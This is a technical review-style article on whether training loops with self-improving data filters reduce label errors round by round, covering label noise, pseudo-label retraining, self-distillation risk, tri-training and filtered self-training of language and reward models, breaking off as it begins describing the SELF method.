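# Can a model clean its own training data better each round? Training loops with a self-improving data filter

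## Why can a model become more accurate than the labels it was trained on?

A filtering loop is a way of training models in repeated rounds. In each round, a model scores data, the accepted data train the next model, and that model scores data again. The data can come from a fixed pool or from the model's own outputs. The filter, which decides which items to keep, can be the model itself, a separate judge, a program that checks answers, or a vote. A false accept is a bad item that the filter keeps, and a false reject is a good item that it discards. The filter error rate is the share of items that the filter judges wrongly.

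If cleaner data produce a more accurate filter, the filter error rate can fall from round to round. This is possible partly because a model can become more accurate than its labels, the answers attached to its training examples. Researchers call mistakes in these labels label noise.

A model fits one rule to all of its labels, so mistakes in different directions largely cancel out. For example, if 101 nearly identical items each have an independent 40% chance of carrying the wrong yes-or-no label, a majority vote over the labels is wrong only about 2% of the time. A model that has to give similar answers to similar items effectively takes that vote, so it can be far more accurate than its training labels.

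A model can learn the right class from noisy labels as long as that class is the most common label among similar examples, even if it isn't the majority. Suppose there are ten classes and someone replaces 80% of the labels with a wrong class drawn at random. The right class still collects 20% of the labels, and each wrong class only about 9%. Systematic errors, where the mistakes all go the same way, do mislead the model. If annotators call every husky a wolf, the model learns to do the same, and more data only makes it more confident. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, tested an extreme case by replacing every training label in MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, with an incorrect class. Test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% that guessing would give, because the network had learned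 which class never went with each kind of image and avoided predicting it. Its predictions therefore still carried information about the true digit.

Random label errors increase the number of examples a classifier needs, even when the errors cancel out. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (Das, Dhillon and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple classifier for which this increase is easy to compute. There are two classes, +1 and −1, and the classifier is the average of label times input over n examples. An example with a correct label moves the average towards the true dividing direction, and an example with a flipped label moves it back. If a share p of the labels is flipped, the useful part of the average shrinks to (1 − 2p) of its full size, while the random part still falls as 1/√n. To get back to the same ratio of signal to noise, the classifier needs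 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many examples, which is 25 times as many at p = 0.4 and 100 times as many at p = 0.45. The paper also proves a lower bound with the same dependence on p for every possible classifier in this setting.

### Common patterns before wrong labels

All this assumes that the model is too constrained to fit each label separately, but large networks can fit even a training set whose labels are pure noise. A network that has fit every label in its training set reproduces the wrong ones too. It would be useless as a filter on that data, because its predictions would match every label.

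It helps that networks learn simple patterns first, even when they later memorise the training data. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) traces this finding to Arpit and colleagues, who reported it in 2017. In 2020, Li and colleagues proved that gradient descent with early stopping is robust to label noise, and Liu and colleagues used the effect in a training method that adds a penalty to discourage the network from learning wrong labels. The usual explanation is again a kind of averaging, in which thousands of examples that share a pattern push the weights in the same direction at every step and outweigh the push from a single wrong label.

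The effect can be large. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5% of them with a wrong sum. By step 4,000 the model gave the correct first digit for nearly all of the additions with wrong training answers, although it had never seen the correct ones. It began to switch to the wrong sums only after step 5,000. Even for the errors it had memorised, Du and colleagues could read the correct digit from the model's second layer in about half of cases, and the memorised wrong digit in about 10%. One layer later the figures were close to 0% and 100%.

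This order has exceptions. Du and colleagues point to grokking, in which a network memorises its training set first and finds the general rule much later. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports a more direct counterexample in full-batch training, where each update uses the whole training set. Networks learning modular arithmetic fitted the wrong labels before the right ones, and the gap was widest when wrong labels were rare. The suggested reason is that a wrong label can produce a larger correction per example. A three-layer network on MNIST behaved the same way under full-batch training. So an early checkpoint may already have fitted wrong labels.

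### Retraining on the model's own answers

If a model is more accurate than its labels, its predictions might make better labels. The simplest form of the cycle is to train a model on the given labels, have it label the same inputs, and train again from scratch on those predicted labels, or pseudo-labels. Das and colleagues call this full retraining. They prove that, in their two-class setting, it improves on the first round of training if p is close enough to one half and n lies, up to constants and a logarithmic factor, between d/(1 − 2p)² and d²/(1 − 2p)², where d is the number of features. The lower limit is natural, because the first model must be more accurate than its labels before its predictions can improve on them. They suspect that the upper limit is an artefact of the proof.

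The first model's error shrinks roughly as exp(−c(1 − 2p)²n/d), and the second model's shrinks faster, roughly as exp(−c′(1 − 2p)n/d). At p = 0.45, (1 − 2p)² is 0.01 and 1 − 2p is 0.1. The second model does better because the first errs mostly on inputs near the border between the classes and gets the distant ones right, so the second average contains far fewer flipped labels.

The theorem guarantees an improvement only when p is above roughly 0.4996, because the constants c and c′ are far apart in the published bounds (160 and 1/8, before factors that the two share). For realistic noise, the evidence has to come from experiments. In a simulation with 300 examples, 50 features and p = 0.4, retraining raised test accuracy from 89% to 97.67% when the classes were far apart, but accuracy stayed at 68% when they were closer together.

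The larger experiments use label differential privacy, which protects people by randomising their labels before training. A smaller privacy parameter ε means more noise. Here Das and colleagues add consensus-based retraining, in which they train the second model only on items where the first model's prediction matches the given label. The table shows the test accuracy of the three models and the accuracy of the labels in the training set.

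| Dataset and ε | Given labels correct | First model | Full retraining | Consensus retraining | Share of items kept | Kept labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 0.5 | 35.5% | 69.2% | 75.6% | 81.0% | 32% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 32.6% | 57.8% | 60.1% | 63.8% | 31% | 76.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 3 | 76.7% | 85.2% | 86.7% | 87.7% | 76% | 95.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 3 | 22.4% | 23.5% | 24.4% | 30.0% | 11% | 76.1% |
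| CIFAR-100, 5 | 68.1% | 55.8% | 57.0% | 59.5% | 56% | 94.8% |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and AG News is a set of news articles in four topics. A small BERT language model reached 69.2% accuracy on it after training on labels of which only about a third were right. One round of filtering cut contamination, the share of bad items among those kept, from 64.5% to 23.5%, and accuracy rose to 81.0%. The same model reaches 91.0% without any privacy noise, so one round closed a little over half of the gap.

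Such a crude filter works so well because the model and the given labels make nearly independent mistakes, which one can check from the published numbers. On the AG News training set, the model's predictions are right for 66.8% of items and the given labels for 35.5%, with the wrong labels spread evenly over the other three topics. If their mistakes were fully independent, the two would agree on about 31% of items and be right on about 77% of those. The measured figures are 32% and 76.5%. If the model had memorised its labels, it would have agreed with all of them and the filter would have removed nothing.

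In the last row of the table, the first model was less accurate on the training set than the labels were (66.5% against 68.1%), but filtering still added 3.7 points of test accuracy. A model can help filter labels that are more accurate than its own answers, as long as it and the labels are wrong on different examples.

The benefit shrinks when the model tends to memorise. The CIFAR runs in the table used 5,000 images with clean labels to decide when to stop training, outside information that a developer may not have. Das and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100 experiment at ε = 4 on a larger network, without the clean images and with 100 passes through the data instead of 40. The first model's accuracy dropped from 37.5% to 26.0%, and the gain from consensus retraining fell from 6.3 points to 4.4.

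They also tried a filter that ignores the given labels and keeps the half of the items on which the model is most confident. On CIFAR-100 at ε = 3, this reached 25.0%, against 30.0% for consensus and 24.4% for no filter. The two filters kept very different amounts of data, which confounds the comparison, but the result suggests that most of the consensus filter's benefit came from the given labels, even though they were noisy, because they came from a source other than the model.

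Deliberately randomised labels are the easiest case. With labels from human annotators on CIFAR-100, the first model scored 55.5%, almost the same as in the last row of the table, but consensus retraining added only 2.2 points. People confuse classes that look alike, and a network tends to confuse the same ones. Averaging also fails when there is too much random noise. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026) models a student that learns only from its teacher's predictions and corrects wrong labels by pooling the labels of similar items. Once the noise passes a certain level, which is below one half, too many of those similar items have wrong labels, and the student is exactly as accurate as the labels. The paper also proves that extrapolating past the student's prediction by a suitable amount restores perfect accuracy at any noise level below one half.

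More rounds of retraining can raise accuracy further. *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining* (Javanmard, Das and colleagues, 2025) tested ten rounds on two image tasks with 45% of the labels flipped. Consensus retraining made most of its gain in the first round. On chest X-rays, its accuracy rose from 64.6% to 68.3% after one round and 70.0% after ten. On telling pho from ramen, it rose from 58.1% to 63.6% and then 64.9%. The paper's own method discards no examples and uses the known noise rate to combine the model's score and the given label into an estimate of how likely each class is. It improved more slowly at first but after ten rounds reached 71.4% on chest X-rays and 76.6% on pho and ramen, though the second figure had a standard deviation of 6 points over three runs. According to the paper's theory of this method, retraining improves a poor model but can damage one that is already good.

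### Repeated rounds remove noise and signal

*Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) shows exactly how repetition can first help and then hurt, in a model simple enough to solve. The ICML 2026 version is titled *Why Self-Distillation Helps and Hurts*, which fits better because self-distillation means training on all of the previous model's predictions, without selecting among them.

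The task is linear regression. Each label is y = xᵀβ + ε, where x is a vector of p features, β holds the true coefficients and ε is random noise with variance σ². Because there are more features than examples (p > n), many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly, and the procedure picks the smallest one as the first model (round t = 0). In every later round, it draws n new inputs, labels them with the current model's predictions without adding noise, and fits a new model to these examples alone.

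With 1,000 features, the 500 new inputs span at most 500 directions in feature space. The new data contain no information about the old model's coefficients along the remaining directions, so the smallest-coefficient fit sets them to zero there. Each refit is therefore a projection, β̂(t) = P(t)β̂(t − 1), onto the directions that the new inputs span. If the inputs spanned every direction, the new model would copy the old one exactly.

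Each such random projection removes a fixed share of the noise in the first model, half of its squared length when p = 2n, because the noise has no preferred direction. The next round's inputs span a different set of directions, so projecting onto them removes half of the noise that remains. The signal shrinks less if it lies along a direction in which the inputs vary strongly, because the span of almost any batch of inputs will nearly contain that direction. Each round still removes a little of the signal, and the procedure never restores it.

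Wu and colleagues calculate both effects in the limit of large n and p. In their basic case the inputs have variance s along one direction and variance 1 along all others, and β lies along the special direction with squared length r². Write τ = p/n − 1. The risk, meaning the expected squared gap between the model's prediction and the true noiseless value on a new input, is the sum of a systematic part B(t) and a stochastic part V(t):

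R(t) = B(t) + V(t)

B(t) = r²s · [1 − (s/(s + τ))^(t+1)]²

V(t) = V(t − 1)/(1 + τ) + τr² · s^(2t+1)/(s + τ)^(2t+2)

V(0) = σ²/τ + τr²s/(s + τ)²

B(t) grows every round because the surviving share of the signal is (s/(s + τ))^(t+1). The first term of V(t) is the old noise after another projection. The second is a small error that each round adds, because a random batch of inputs never captures the signal direction perfectly.

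With r² = 1, s = 25, τ = 1 (twice as many features as examples) and σ² = 4, each refit keeps 25/26 (about 96%) of the signal and halves the inherited stochastic error.

| Round t | Systematic error B(t) | Stochastic error V(t) | Total risk R(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.037 | 4.037 | 4.074 |
| 1 | 0.142 | 2.053 | 2.195 |
| 2 | 0.308 | 1.058 | 1.366 |
| 3 | 0.527 | 0.558 | 1.085 |
| 4 | 0.793 | 0.306 | 1.099 |

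The labels have a squared error of 4, so the first model, at 4.074, is slightly worse than the labels it learned from. After three rounds, the model's error is little more than a quarter of the labels' error, even though it has received no new information about the right answers. The fourth round removes 0.252 of stochastic error but adds 0.266 of systematic error, so the total error starts to rise, and it keeps rising in later rounds. By round 13 it is about 4.49, worse than where it started, and in the limit it approaches 25, the error of a model that predicts zero for everything.

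The risk follows a U shape only if the signal direction stands out from the rest. If it does not (s = 1), signal and noise fade at the same rate, and the risk either falls in every round or rises in every round. If s is very large, the signal hardly fades and the risk keeps falling for a long time. Real data contain many directions of different strengths, and Wu and colleagues show that their contributions add up, each with its own survival rate. In the example above, at the best stopping point, a true pattern along a direction with s = 25 keeps 85% of its strength, while one along a direction with s = 2 keeps only 20%. The procedure cannot distinguish weak but true patterns from noise, so it removes both.

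Wu and colleagues trained a neural network, ResNet-50, on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with randomly corrupted labels. They then trained four successors from scratch, each on a fresh batch labelled by its predecessor. With 40% of the labels corrupted, test error fell from 47.7% to 43.6% by round 2 and then rose to 45.0%. With 80% corrupted, it fell throughout, as expected when there is more noise to remove. This pattern fits the theory, but the 1.4-point rise is weak evidence, because repeated runs of the same procedure in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Das and colleagues had standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.1 points.

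The later decline isn't inevitable either. It happens because each new model learns only from its predecessor's predictions. *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (2026) covers a variant in which each round trains on a mixture of the previous round's labels and the current model's predictions, with the best possible mixing weight. Giving the predictions no weight reproduces the current model, so a round that uses the best weight cannot make things worse. However, this requires finding the best weight in every round.

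### Estimating when to stop

In Wu and colleagues' setting, the best round depends on s, σ² and r², which nobody knows in practice. Their stopping rule estimates the risk curve from the original noisy labels. It extends generalised cross-validation, a standard method that corrects a model's errors on its training data to account for the model having already adapted to those labels.

The iterated version goes back to the first dataset after each round t and computes

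(1/n) Σᵢ [ (yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ̂(t)) + M(t) · (yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ̂(0)) ]²

The first bracket is the current model's error on an original label, and the second is the first model's error on the same label. The numerator of the multiplier M(t) measures how strongly the current model's predictions on the original inputs still depend on the original labels, and the denominator approaches zero as the first model fits those labels more closely. If the first model fits them perfectly, its errors are zero and the multiplier diverges, so Wu and colleagues use the limiting value of the product.

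They prove that for any fixed round this quantity converges to R(t) + σ² as the dataset grows. The unknown σ² is the same in every round, so it doesn't change which round has the lowest value. In the worked example the estimates would settle near 5.09 for round 3 and 5.10 for round 4. A finite dataset could easily put those two in the wrong order, but choosing round 4 would raise the risk by only about 0.01. The same calculation can choose the regularisation strength together with the round, and in simulations its estimates followed the measured risk closely.

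The original labels drop out of training after the first fit, but they are used again to measure how accurate each round is. This works only because their noise averages to zero. If the labels were consistently too high whenever some feature was large, that bias would count as part of the truth, and the round that came closest to reproducing it would score best.

The other limits come from the theoretical model. The proofs are for linear regression with Gaussian inputs, and the correction relies on knowing every projection exactly, which has no ready counterpart in a deep network. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues measured the curve with clean test labels. Noise enters only at the start, whereas a model that judges its data again each round can make new mistakes. Each round also gets new inputs, unlike a loop over a fixed pool. There is no filter, so every pseudo-label goes into the next fit,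 right or wrong. Wu and colleagues list reused data and filtered pseudo-labels among the extensions their theory still needs.

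## When does the error rate fall from one round to the next?

Each round of a filtering loop starts with the errors that the last round left. If e is the current error rate, we can write the rate one round later as e′ = f(e). The error rate falls when f(e) is below e and rises when f(e) is above e. When f(e) = e, the loop is at a fixed point, and another round leaves the error rate unchanged. The loop settles at some fixed points, while others are thresholds, where the error rate falls if it starts just below and rises if it starts just above.

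Majority voting gives a simple example. Three raters answer yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if all three err, which has probability e³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3e²(1 − e). The majority's error rate is therefore e′ = 3e² − 2e³. Now suppose we train three new raters on the majority's answers, each new rater is exactly as accurate as the majority was, and the new raters vote in turn.

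| Starting error | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.216 | 0.120 | 0.040 |
| 0.45 | 0.425 | 0.389 | 0.336 |
| 0.60 | 0.648 | 0.716 | 0.803 |

The error rate e has fixed points at 0, ½ and 1, and it falls from one round to the next when it is between 0 and ½. It falls slowly just below ½ and very quickly near 0, where the next error rate is about 3e², so 1% becomes 0.03%.

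If the raters make identical errors, the vote is the same as any one rater's answer, and e′ = e at every error rate. This is a bigger problem from the second round on, because three new raters trained on the same voted answers would normally learn the same mistakes, and their next vote would change nothing. The table applies to raters whose errors are independent in every round, so a real loop needs some way to keep its raters different.

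Retraining can also introduce errors. If it adds 2 percentage points of error each round, the error rate settles at 2.1% instead of zero, and the threshold drops from 50% to 46%. If it adds more than 9.6 points, both fixed points disappear and the error rate rises from any starting point.

### How a filter changes the odds

Suppose that a share g of the items is good, and that a filter accepts good items at rate b and bad ones at rate a. It keeps gb good items for every (1 − g)a bad ones, so the odds that a kept item is good are

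[g/(1 − g)] × (b/a)

Suppose 60% of the items are good, and the filter keeps a fraction b = 0.8 of the good items and a = 0.4 of the bad ones. The odds that an item is good rise from 1.5 to 3, so 75% of the kept items are good. For a given starting mix, this percentage depends only on the ratio b/a. A filter with b = 0.08 and a = 0.04 would also give 75%, but it would keep a tenth as much data. If a filter keeps a larger fraction of the bad items than of the good ones, the ratio is below one and the data gets worse.

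Repeating this calculation requires assuming that the next model reproduces the kept mixture, so that 75% of its output is good. If it does, and the filter keeps the same a and b, the share of good items rises to 86%, 92% and 96% over the next three rounds. Contamination falls, but the filter itself doesn't improve. On the original items it still rejects 20% of the good ones and accepts 40% of the bad ones, which is a filter error rate of 28% in every round.

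A loop that returns to the same fixed pool can't multiply the odds in this way, because every round starts again with 60% good items. The kept set's error rate then falls only if the ratio b/a grows. Suppose 60% of the pool's yes-or-no labels are correct, and a consensus filter like that of Das and colleagues keeps an item if the model's prediction matches its label. If the model's errors are independent of the label errors, b is the model's accuracy and a is its error rate. A model with 60% accuracy then gives a kept set that is 69% correct. If each new model is as accurate as the set it was trained on, the next two kept sets are 77% and 84% correct. But the second model has trained on the label errors that matched the first model's predictions, so its own errors are no longer independent of the label errors, and the real gains will be smaller.

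How good must the kept set be? Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, answer this for one round of training, with two classes, a linear classifier and unlimited data. If a share p of the labels is wrong before filtering, the outcome depends on whether p is below

p\* = 1/(1 + a/b)

The new model matches the best possible classifier when p is below p\* and predicts the opposite class every time when p is above it. By the odds rule, p\* is the value of p at which half of the kept items are good. It is ½ without a filter and ⅔ for the filter with b = 0.8 and a = 0.4. The theorem assumes that the filter decides on each item independently of the others, and the result depends on the errors only through the rates p, a and b.

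The theorem applies in the limit of unlimited data, but simulations showed the same sudden switch from perfect accuracy to worse than chance. In other simulations, which varied the amount of training data, weaker filters generally produced worse models. With one weak filter, results were best at about 10,000 kept items and worse with more.

Feng and colleagues also trained a transformer to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, then trained a successor on its answers. Their filter kept every answer within 1% of the truth, plus an adjustable share of the others. Without filtering, a successor trained on 10 million generated examples, 50 times as many as the generator was trained on, was still worse than the generator. The successor overtook the generator at a p\* of about 0.65, where the filter rejects a little under half of the wrong answers. Feng and colleagues say this threshold is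 close to the generator's error rate, as the theory predicts, but they report an accuracy of 20.2% for the generator, which would mean an error rate of about 80%.

A perfect filter kept only right answers, but the successor's accuracy only about doubled and stayed well below 100%. Because the successor did not reproduce the share of right answers in the kept data, multiplying the odds again is not enough to predict a second round.

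The same experiment shows that a model's own confidence can be a poor filter. For 60.4% of the matrices, at least one of the generator's 50 best candidates was right. The candidate the generator rated most probable was right for only 19.2%, slightly less often than when the generator produced a single answer.

A stronger model isn't necessarily a better filter. In a test on news summaries written by Llama-2, a fine-tuned Llama-3 model wrote better summaries than Llama-2 but selected training data about as well as random selection did. When Llama-2 selected from its own summaries, the model trained on them was better than the generator. The measured values of p\* agreed with this ranking. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 picked articles that were easy to learn from, in a pool much larger than its original training set, so the new articles may have supplied part of the gain.

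### More labels or cleaner labels

A loop that labels new data has to decide how many wrong labels it can afford. The usual starting point is a result by Angluin and Laird on random label noise, in which every label has the same probability η of being flipped. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains why such noise preserves the expected ranking of classifiers. A classifier with true error e disagrees with the noisy labels at rate

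η + (1 − 2η)e

As long as η is below one half, the classifier with the lowest true error also disagrees with the labels least often. The differences between classifiers shrink by the factor 1 − 2η, however, so it takes more data to see them. If a learner picks the best of N candidate rules, Angluin and Laird's bound says that it needs about

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / [ε²(1 − 2η)²]

examples to reach an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ. This is the same factor (1 − 2p)² that appeared in the analysis by Das and colleagues. One can read m(1 − 2η)² as the number of clean labels that the noisy set is worth.

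*Tri-training* (Zhou and Li, 2005) turns this bound into a rule for a filtering loop. Three classifiers are trained on different random samples of a small labelled set. In each round, an unlabelled item is added to one classifier's training set if the other two agree on its label. The original labelled items always stay in the training sets, while items pseudo-labelled in the previous round return to the unlabelled pool. At the end, the three classifiers vote.

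If the two teachers each err independently on 30% of yes-or-no items, they agree on 58% of the items, and the agreed label is wrong on 15.5% of those. The table shows what such labels would be worth when added to 100 clean ones.

| Added pseudo-labels | Share of them wrong | Number wrong | Worth in clean labels, m(1 − 2η)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0 | 100 |
| 400 | 40% | 160 | 65 |
| 400 | 20% | 80 | 231 |
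| 600 | 15% | 90 | 386 |
| 600 | 12% | 72 | 442 |

Adding 400 labels that are 20% wrong more than doubles the value of the set, but adding 400 that are 40% wrong makes it worse than using no pseudo-labels. Let L(t) be the number of pseudo-labels in round t and e(t) the share of them that is wrong. Tri-training updates a classifier only if

0 < e(t)/e(t − 1) < L(t − 1)/L(t) < 1

The inequality requires the new batch to be larger than the last one and to contain fewer wrong labels in total. After a round with 400 labels and 80 errors, a batch of 600 with 72 errors passes. The inequality is sufficient but not necessary for improvement, so a batch of 600 with 90 errors fails even though it would still be an improvement by the bound. Tri-training would then drop items from that batch at random until 533 remained, with an expected 79.95 errors.

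The rule has two weaknesses. First, it treats the errors on which two trained classifiers agree as random noise, although they tend to fall on particular kinds of items. Second, the loop can't measure e(t) directly. Zhou and Li estimate it as the fraction of labelled examples that both teachers get wrong, among those where they agree. The classifiers were trained on these examples, so the estimate is too low, and a network that has memorised them would get an estimate of zero regardless of its real error.

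In *Revisiting Tri-training of Dependency Parsers*, Wagner and Foster (2021) report that in 2012 Guo and Li criticised both the update rule and this way of estimating errors. One of Guo and Li's two modified methods improved results in 29 of 33 test cases. Wagner and Foster trained grammar parsers with tri-training and noticed that the three parsers rarely agreed on long sentences. A filter based on agreement therefore keeps mostly short sentences, and an error rate measured on all the labelled sentences may be wrong for these.

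Improvement also depends on the classifiers staying different. Zhou and Li point out that if they are identical, tri-training becomes ordinary self-training. Wang and Zhou, in *Analyzing Co-training Style Algorithms*, prove that two learners can improve each other without separate sets of features as long as the learners differ enough. They also explain theoretically why such training eventually stops helping. This could happen because learners that keep training on each other's labels become more alike.

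### When similar items correct wrong labels

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which deep networks can correct labels by pooling similar examples, as the models in the previous section did. Two items count as neighbours if small changes, such as cropping an image or shifting its pixels slightly, can make them coincide. The main condition, called expansion, is that within each class, any sufficiently small set of items has a neighbourhood at least c times as large as the set. The wrongly labelled items then have correctly labelled neighbours with at least c − 1 times their own mass. If the new model has to give neighbours the same answer, it therefore disagrees with fewer pseudo-labels by correcting the wrong ones than by spreading them.

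A second condition, separation, says that such small changes can alter the true class for at most a share μ of items. The error of the new model is then at most

e′ ≤ [2/(c − 1)]e + [2c/(c − 1)]μ

Wei and colleagues prove the bound by constructing a training objective that combines disagreement with the pseudo-labels and inconsistency between neighbours, weighted so that its value is never below a model's true error. They evaluate it for the perfect classifier, which disagrees with the pseudo-labels at rate e and is inconsistent on at most a share μ of items. This gives the right-hand side above. The model that minimises the objective has a value no higher than the perfect classifier's, so its true error is also no higher than the right-hand side.

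The theorem requires c > 3 and fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels wrong in every class. For Gaussian clusters, Wei and colleagues show that c = 6 is possible for error sets of up to 16% of a class. If μ is 0.5%, the bound becomes 0.4e + 0.012. Starting from an error of 15% in each class, the bound falls to 7.2%, 4.1% and 2.8% over the first three rounds and approaches a fixed point at 2%. More rounds can't lower it below 2% because of items near the class borders.

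But the theorem covers a single refit, and the condition on each class must hold again before the next one. With two equally common classes, an overall error of 7.2% means at most 14.4% in either class, so the condition still holds. With ten equally common classes, all the errors could be in one class, giving that class an error rate of 72%. Expansion is also hard to check, because it has to hold for the whole population of possible items. Real training images are too far apart to show the neighbours of misclassified examples, so Wei and colleagues had to find them using images from a generative model.

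*Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models* (Frei, Zou and colleagues, 2021) does follow a loop through many rounds, but for much simpler data. The items form two round clusters, one for each class, and a linear classifier starts with some error. At every step the classifier labels a fresh batch of items, and training moves it slightly towards a better fit to those labels. Each pseudo-label always matches the item's side of the dividing line, so the loss depends only on the item's distance from the line. Each step therefore tends to turn the line away from crowded regions and into the gap between the clusters.

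If the starting error is below a certain constant, the classifier comes within any chosen ε of the best possible accuracy. It needs roughly d/ε² unlabelled items, where d is the number of features. For well-separated clusters, about d labelled examples are enough to produce the starting classifier, no matter how small ε is.

The "weak learner" of the title has to be very accurate, though. With Gaussian clusters and the standard logistic loss, the formula for the constant gives at most about 0.08%, so the guarantee applies only if the classifier is already right more than 99.9% of the time. Constants in such proofs are usually loose, and self-training may well work from a much worse start, but this theorem doesn't show that. The loop also uses every pseudo-label, without a filter, and the gap between the clusters has to coincide with the border between the classes. If the widest gap separated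 photographs taken by day from those taken at night, the unlabelled data would contain no evidence that this was the wrong distinction.

### Is a better-than-chance start enough?

In the voting example, any error rate below one half was low enough. In *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024) make a similar claim for reward models, which score a language model's answers. They train a reward model on 15% of the human comparisons in a dataset, use it to score the remaining answers, keep the pairs on which it is confident, and train again.

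According to Huang and colleagues' theorem, accuracy never falls from one round to the next if the first model is more than 50% accurate and if confident labels are more than 50% correct in every round. The second assumption already covers most of what a proof would have to establish, because it guarantees that the filter stays reliable however the model changes. It is still too weak, because it would allow a model with 75% accuracy to train on labels of which only 51% are correct, which could easily make the model worse. At this point in the proof, they write that retraining "reinforces correct predictions", but they don't rule out that it reinforces wrong ones too. They acknowledge that the method still needs a rigorous theoretical analysis.

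The experiments are more convincing than the theorem. Across three models and four datasets, the loop raised accuracy at choosing the better of two answers by 7.9 percentage points on average. On a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness, Llama-3 8B went from 56.9% to 68.6%, compared with 70.5% for the same model trained on all the human labels. The first round usually brought the largest gain, about 4.5 points on average over three of the datasets. In the second round, Llama-2 13B's accuracy fell on one dataset, which can't happen if the theorem's assumptions hold. Huang and colleagues then switched to pairs of more similar answers for the third round, and accuracy rose again.

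### When any share of correct outside answers is enough

Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) prove in *Escaping Collapse* that a loop needs no threshold if it has a perfect filter and a steady supply of outside answers. Their language model starts out wrong on every question in a fixed set. In each round it gives k answers to every question, and an exact check keeps one correct answer if there is any. The questions it failed go to an outside source, which answers at least a share β of them correctly. The loop doesn't check these outside answers, so wrong ones also enter the training data. The next model trains on everything collected so far.

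If the outside source gets a question right, the next model gives that answer some of the time, the check recognises it, and the loop adds it to the data again in every later round. A wrong outside answer never passes the check, so the question goes back to the outside source. With high probability, the share of questions without any correct answer in the data therefore falls at least by the factor 1 − β per round:

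u′ ≤ (1 − β)u

The only fixed point of this bound is zero, so the loop converges for any β above zero. To reach an error of at most ε, it needs

T ≥ ln(2/ε)/β + 2α/(βε) + 1

rounds, where α is the total weight of the outside answers added in each round. With β, ε and α all at 5%, this comes to 115 rounds. For 7,000 questions the model would have to give about 370 answers to each question in every round.

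Under the odds rule, the exact check has a = 0, so b/a is infinite and even a rare correct answer can take over. This result depends on three strong assumptions. The check must never make a mistake on the model's answers. The new model must exactly reproduce the proportions of answers in its training data, even for answers with a tiny weight. The outside source must get a share β of the remaining questions right, even as the easy ones drop out. Amin and colleagues argue that people could maintain this share by correcting the model's latest attempts instead of writing answers from scratch. The guarantee also covers only the questions in the training set.

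They tested the method with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and short Python tasks (MBPP). The table gives accuracy on new problems after five rounds.

| Training | GSM8K | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.9% | 27.4% |
| All of the model's own answers | 15.3% | 19.4% |
| Only its correct answers | 37.1% | 32.0% |
| Correct answers plus outside answers to failed problems | 44.6% | 32.8% |
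| Correct answers plus outside answers to random problems | 42.0% | 33.4% |

Fine-tuning on the human-written solutions reached 36.9% on GSM8K and 25.8% on MBPP, and filtering alone beat both scores. Filtering can work without outside answers because the model could already solve some problems at the start, unlike the model in the theorem. Outside answers clearly helped on GSM8K but made little difference on MBPP, which had only 374 training problems.

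The "outside" source in these experiments was the original Gemma model with a fixed number of attempts. The experimenters picked out its correct answers with the same kind of check, so the information from outside the model was the answer key or the program tests. As the remaining problems became harder, the source's accuracy stayed roughly constant on GSM8K but fell on MBPP, so the assumption of a steady β held only for GSM8K.

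### What the conditions share and where they differ

| Result | What the loop needs at the start | What has to be true of the errors | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Li | Three different classifiers | Random, with a total number that falls each round | A lower bound on the error the classifier may have |
| Feng and colleagues | More than half of the kept items good | Independent selection of items | The best possible classifier after one round, with unlimited data |
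| Wei and colleagues | Under a third wrong in every class | Wrong items have many correct neighbours | A smaller error after one round, down to a floor |
| Frei and colleagues | An error below a very small constant | The gap in the data matches the class border | Nearly the best possible accuracy |
| Huang and colleagues | Accuracy above 50% | Confident labels stay mostly correct | No fall in accuracy, though the proof is incomplete |
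| Amin and colleagues | Nothing | An exact check, and some correct outside answers to any remaining questions | Nearly perfect answers on the training questions |

In all of these results, the error rate keeps falling only if correct answers have an advantage over wrong ones each time the next model trains. A low error rate doesn't provide this advantage by itself. The advantage can come from independent classifiers, correctly labelled neighbours or an exact check, all of which depend on something that the model's confidence in its own answers can't provide.

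The results differ most in what they assume about the learner. Wei and colleagues need a model that corrects some of its training labels by not fitting them. Amin and colleagues need one that fits its training data exactly, including wrong answers, because an exact check will later pick out the right ones. These requirements conflict, so one can't simply combine the two guarantees, and a developer without an exact check has to rely on a model that resists fitting its wrong labels.

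## Has a filter been shown to improve when it selects from a fixed pool of data?

Loops over a fixed pool have produced better models for several rounds in a row, but most of the evidence that their filters made fewer mistakes is indirect. With a fixed pool, the kept set gets cleaner only if the filter gets better at telling good items from bad ones. Researchers could measure this by counting false accepts and false rejects in each round, but they have usually reported the trained model's accuracy instead.

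### Filtering wrong image labels

Nguyen, Mummadi and colleagues (2019), in *SELF*, built such a loop for image classifiers. They train a network on all the given labels and stop when its accuracy on a validation set stops rising. For each training image, they keep a running average of the network's predictions:

z̄ ← αz̄ + (1 − α)ẑ

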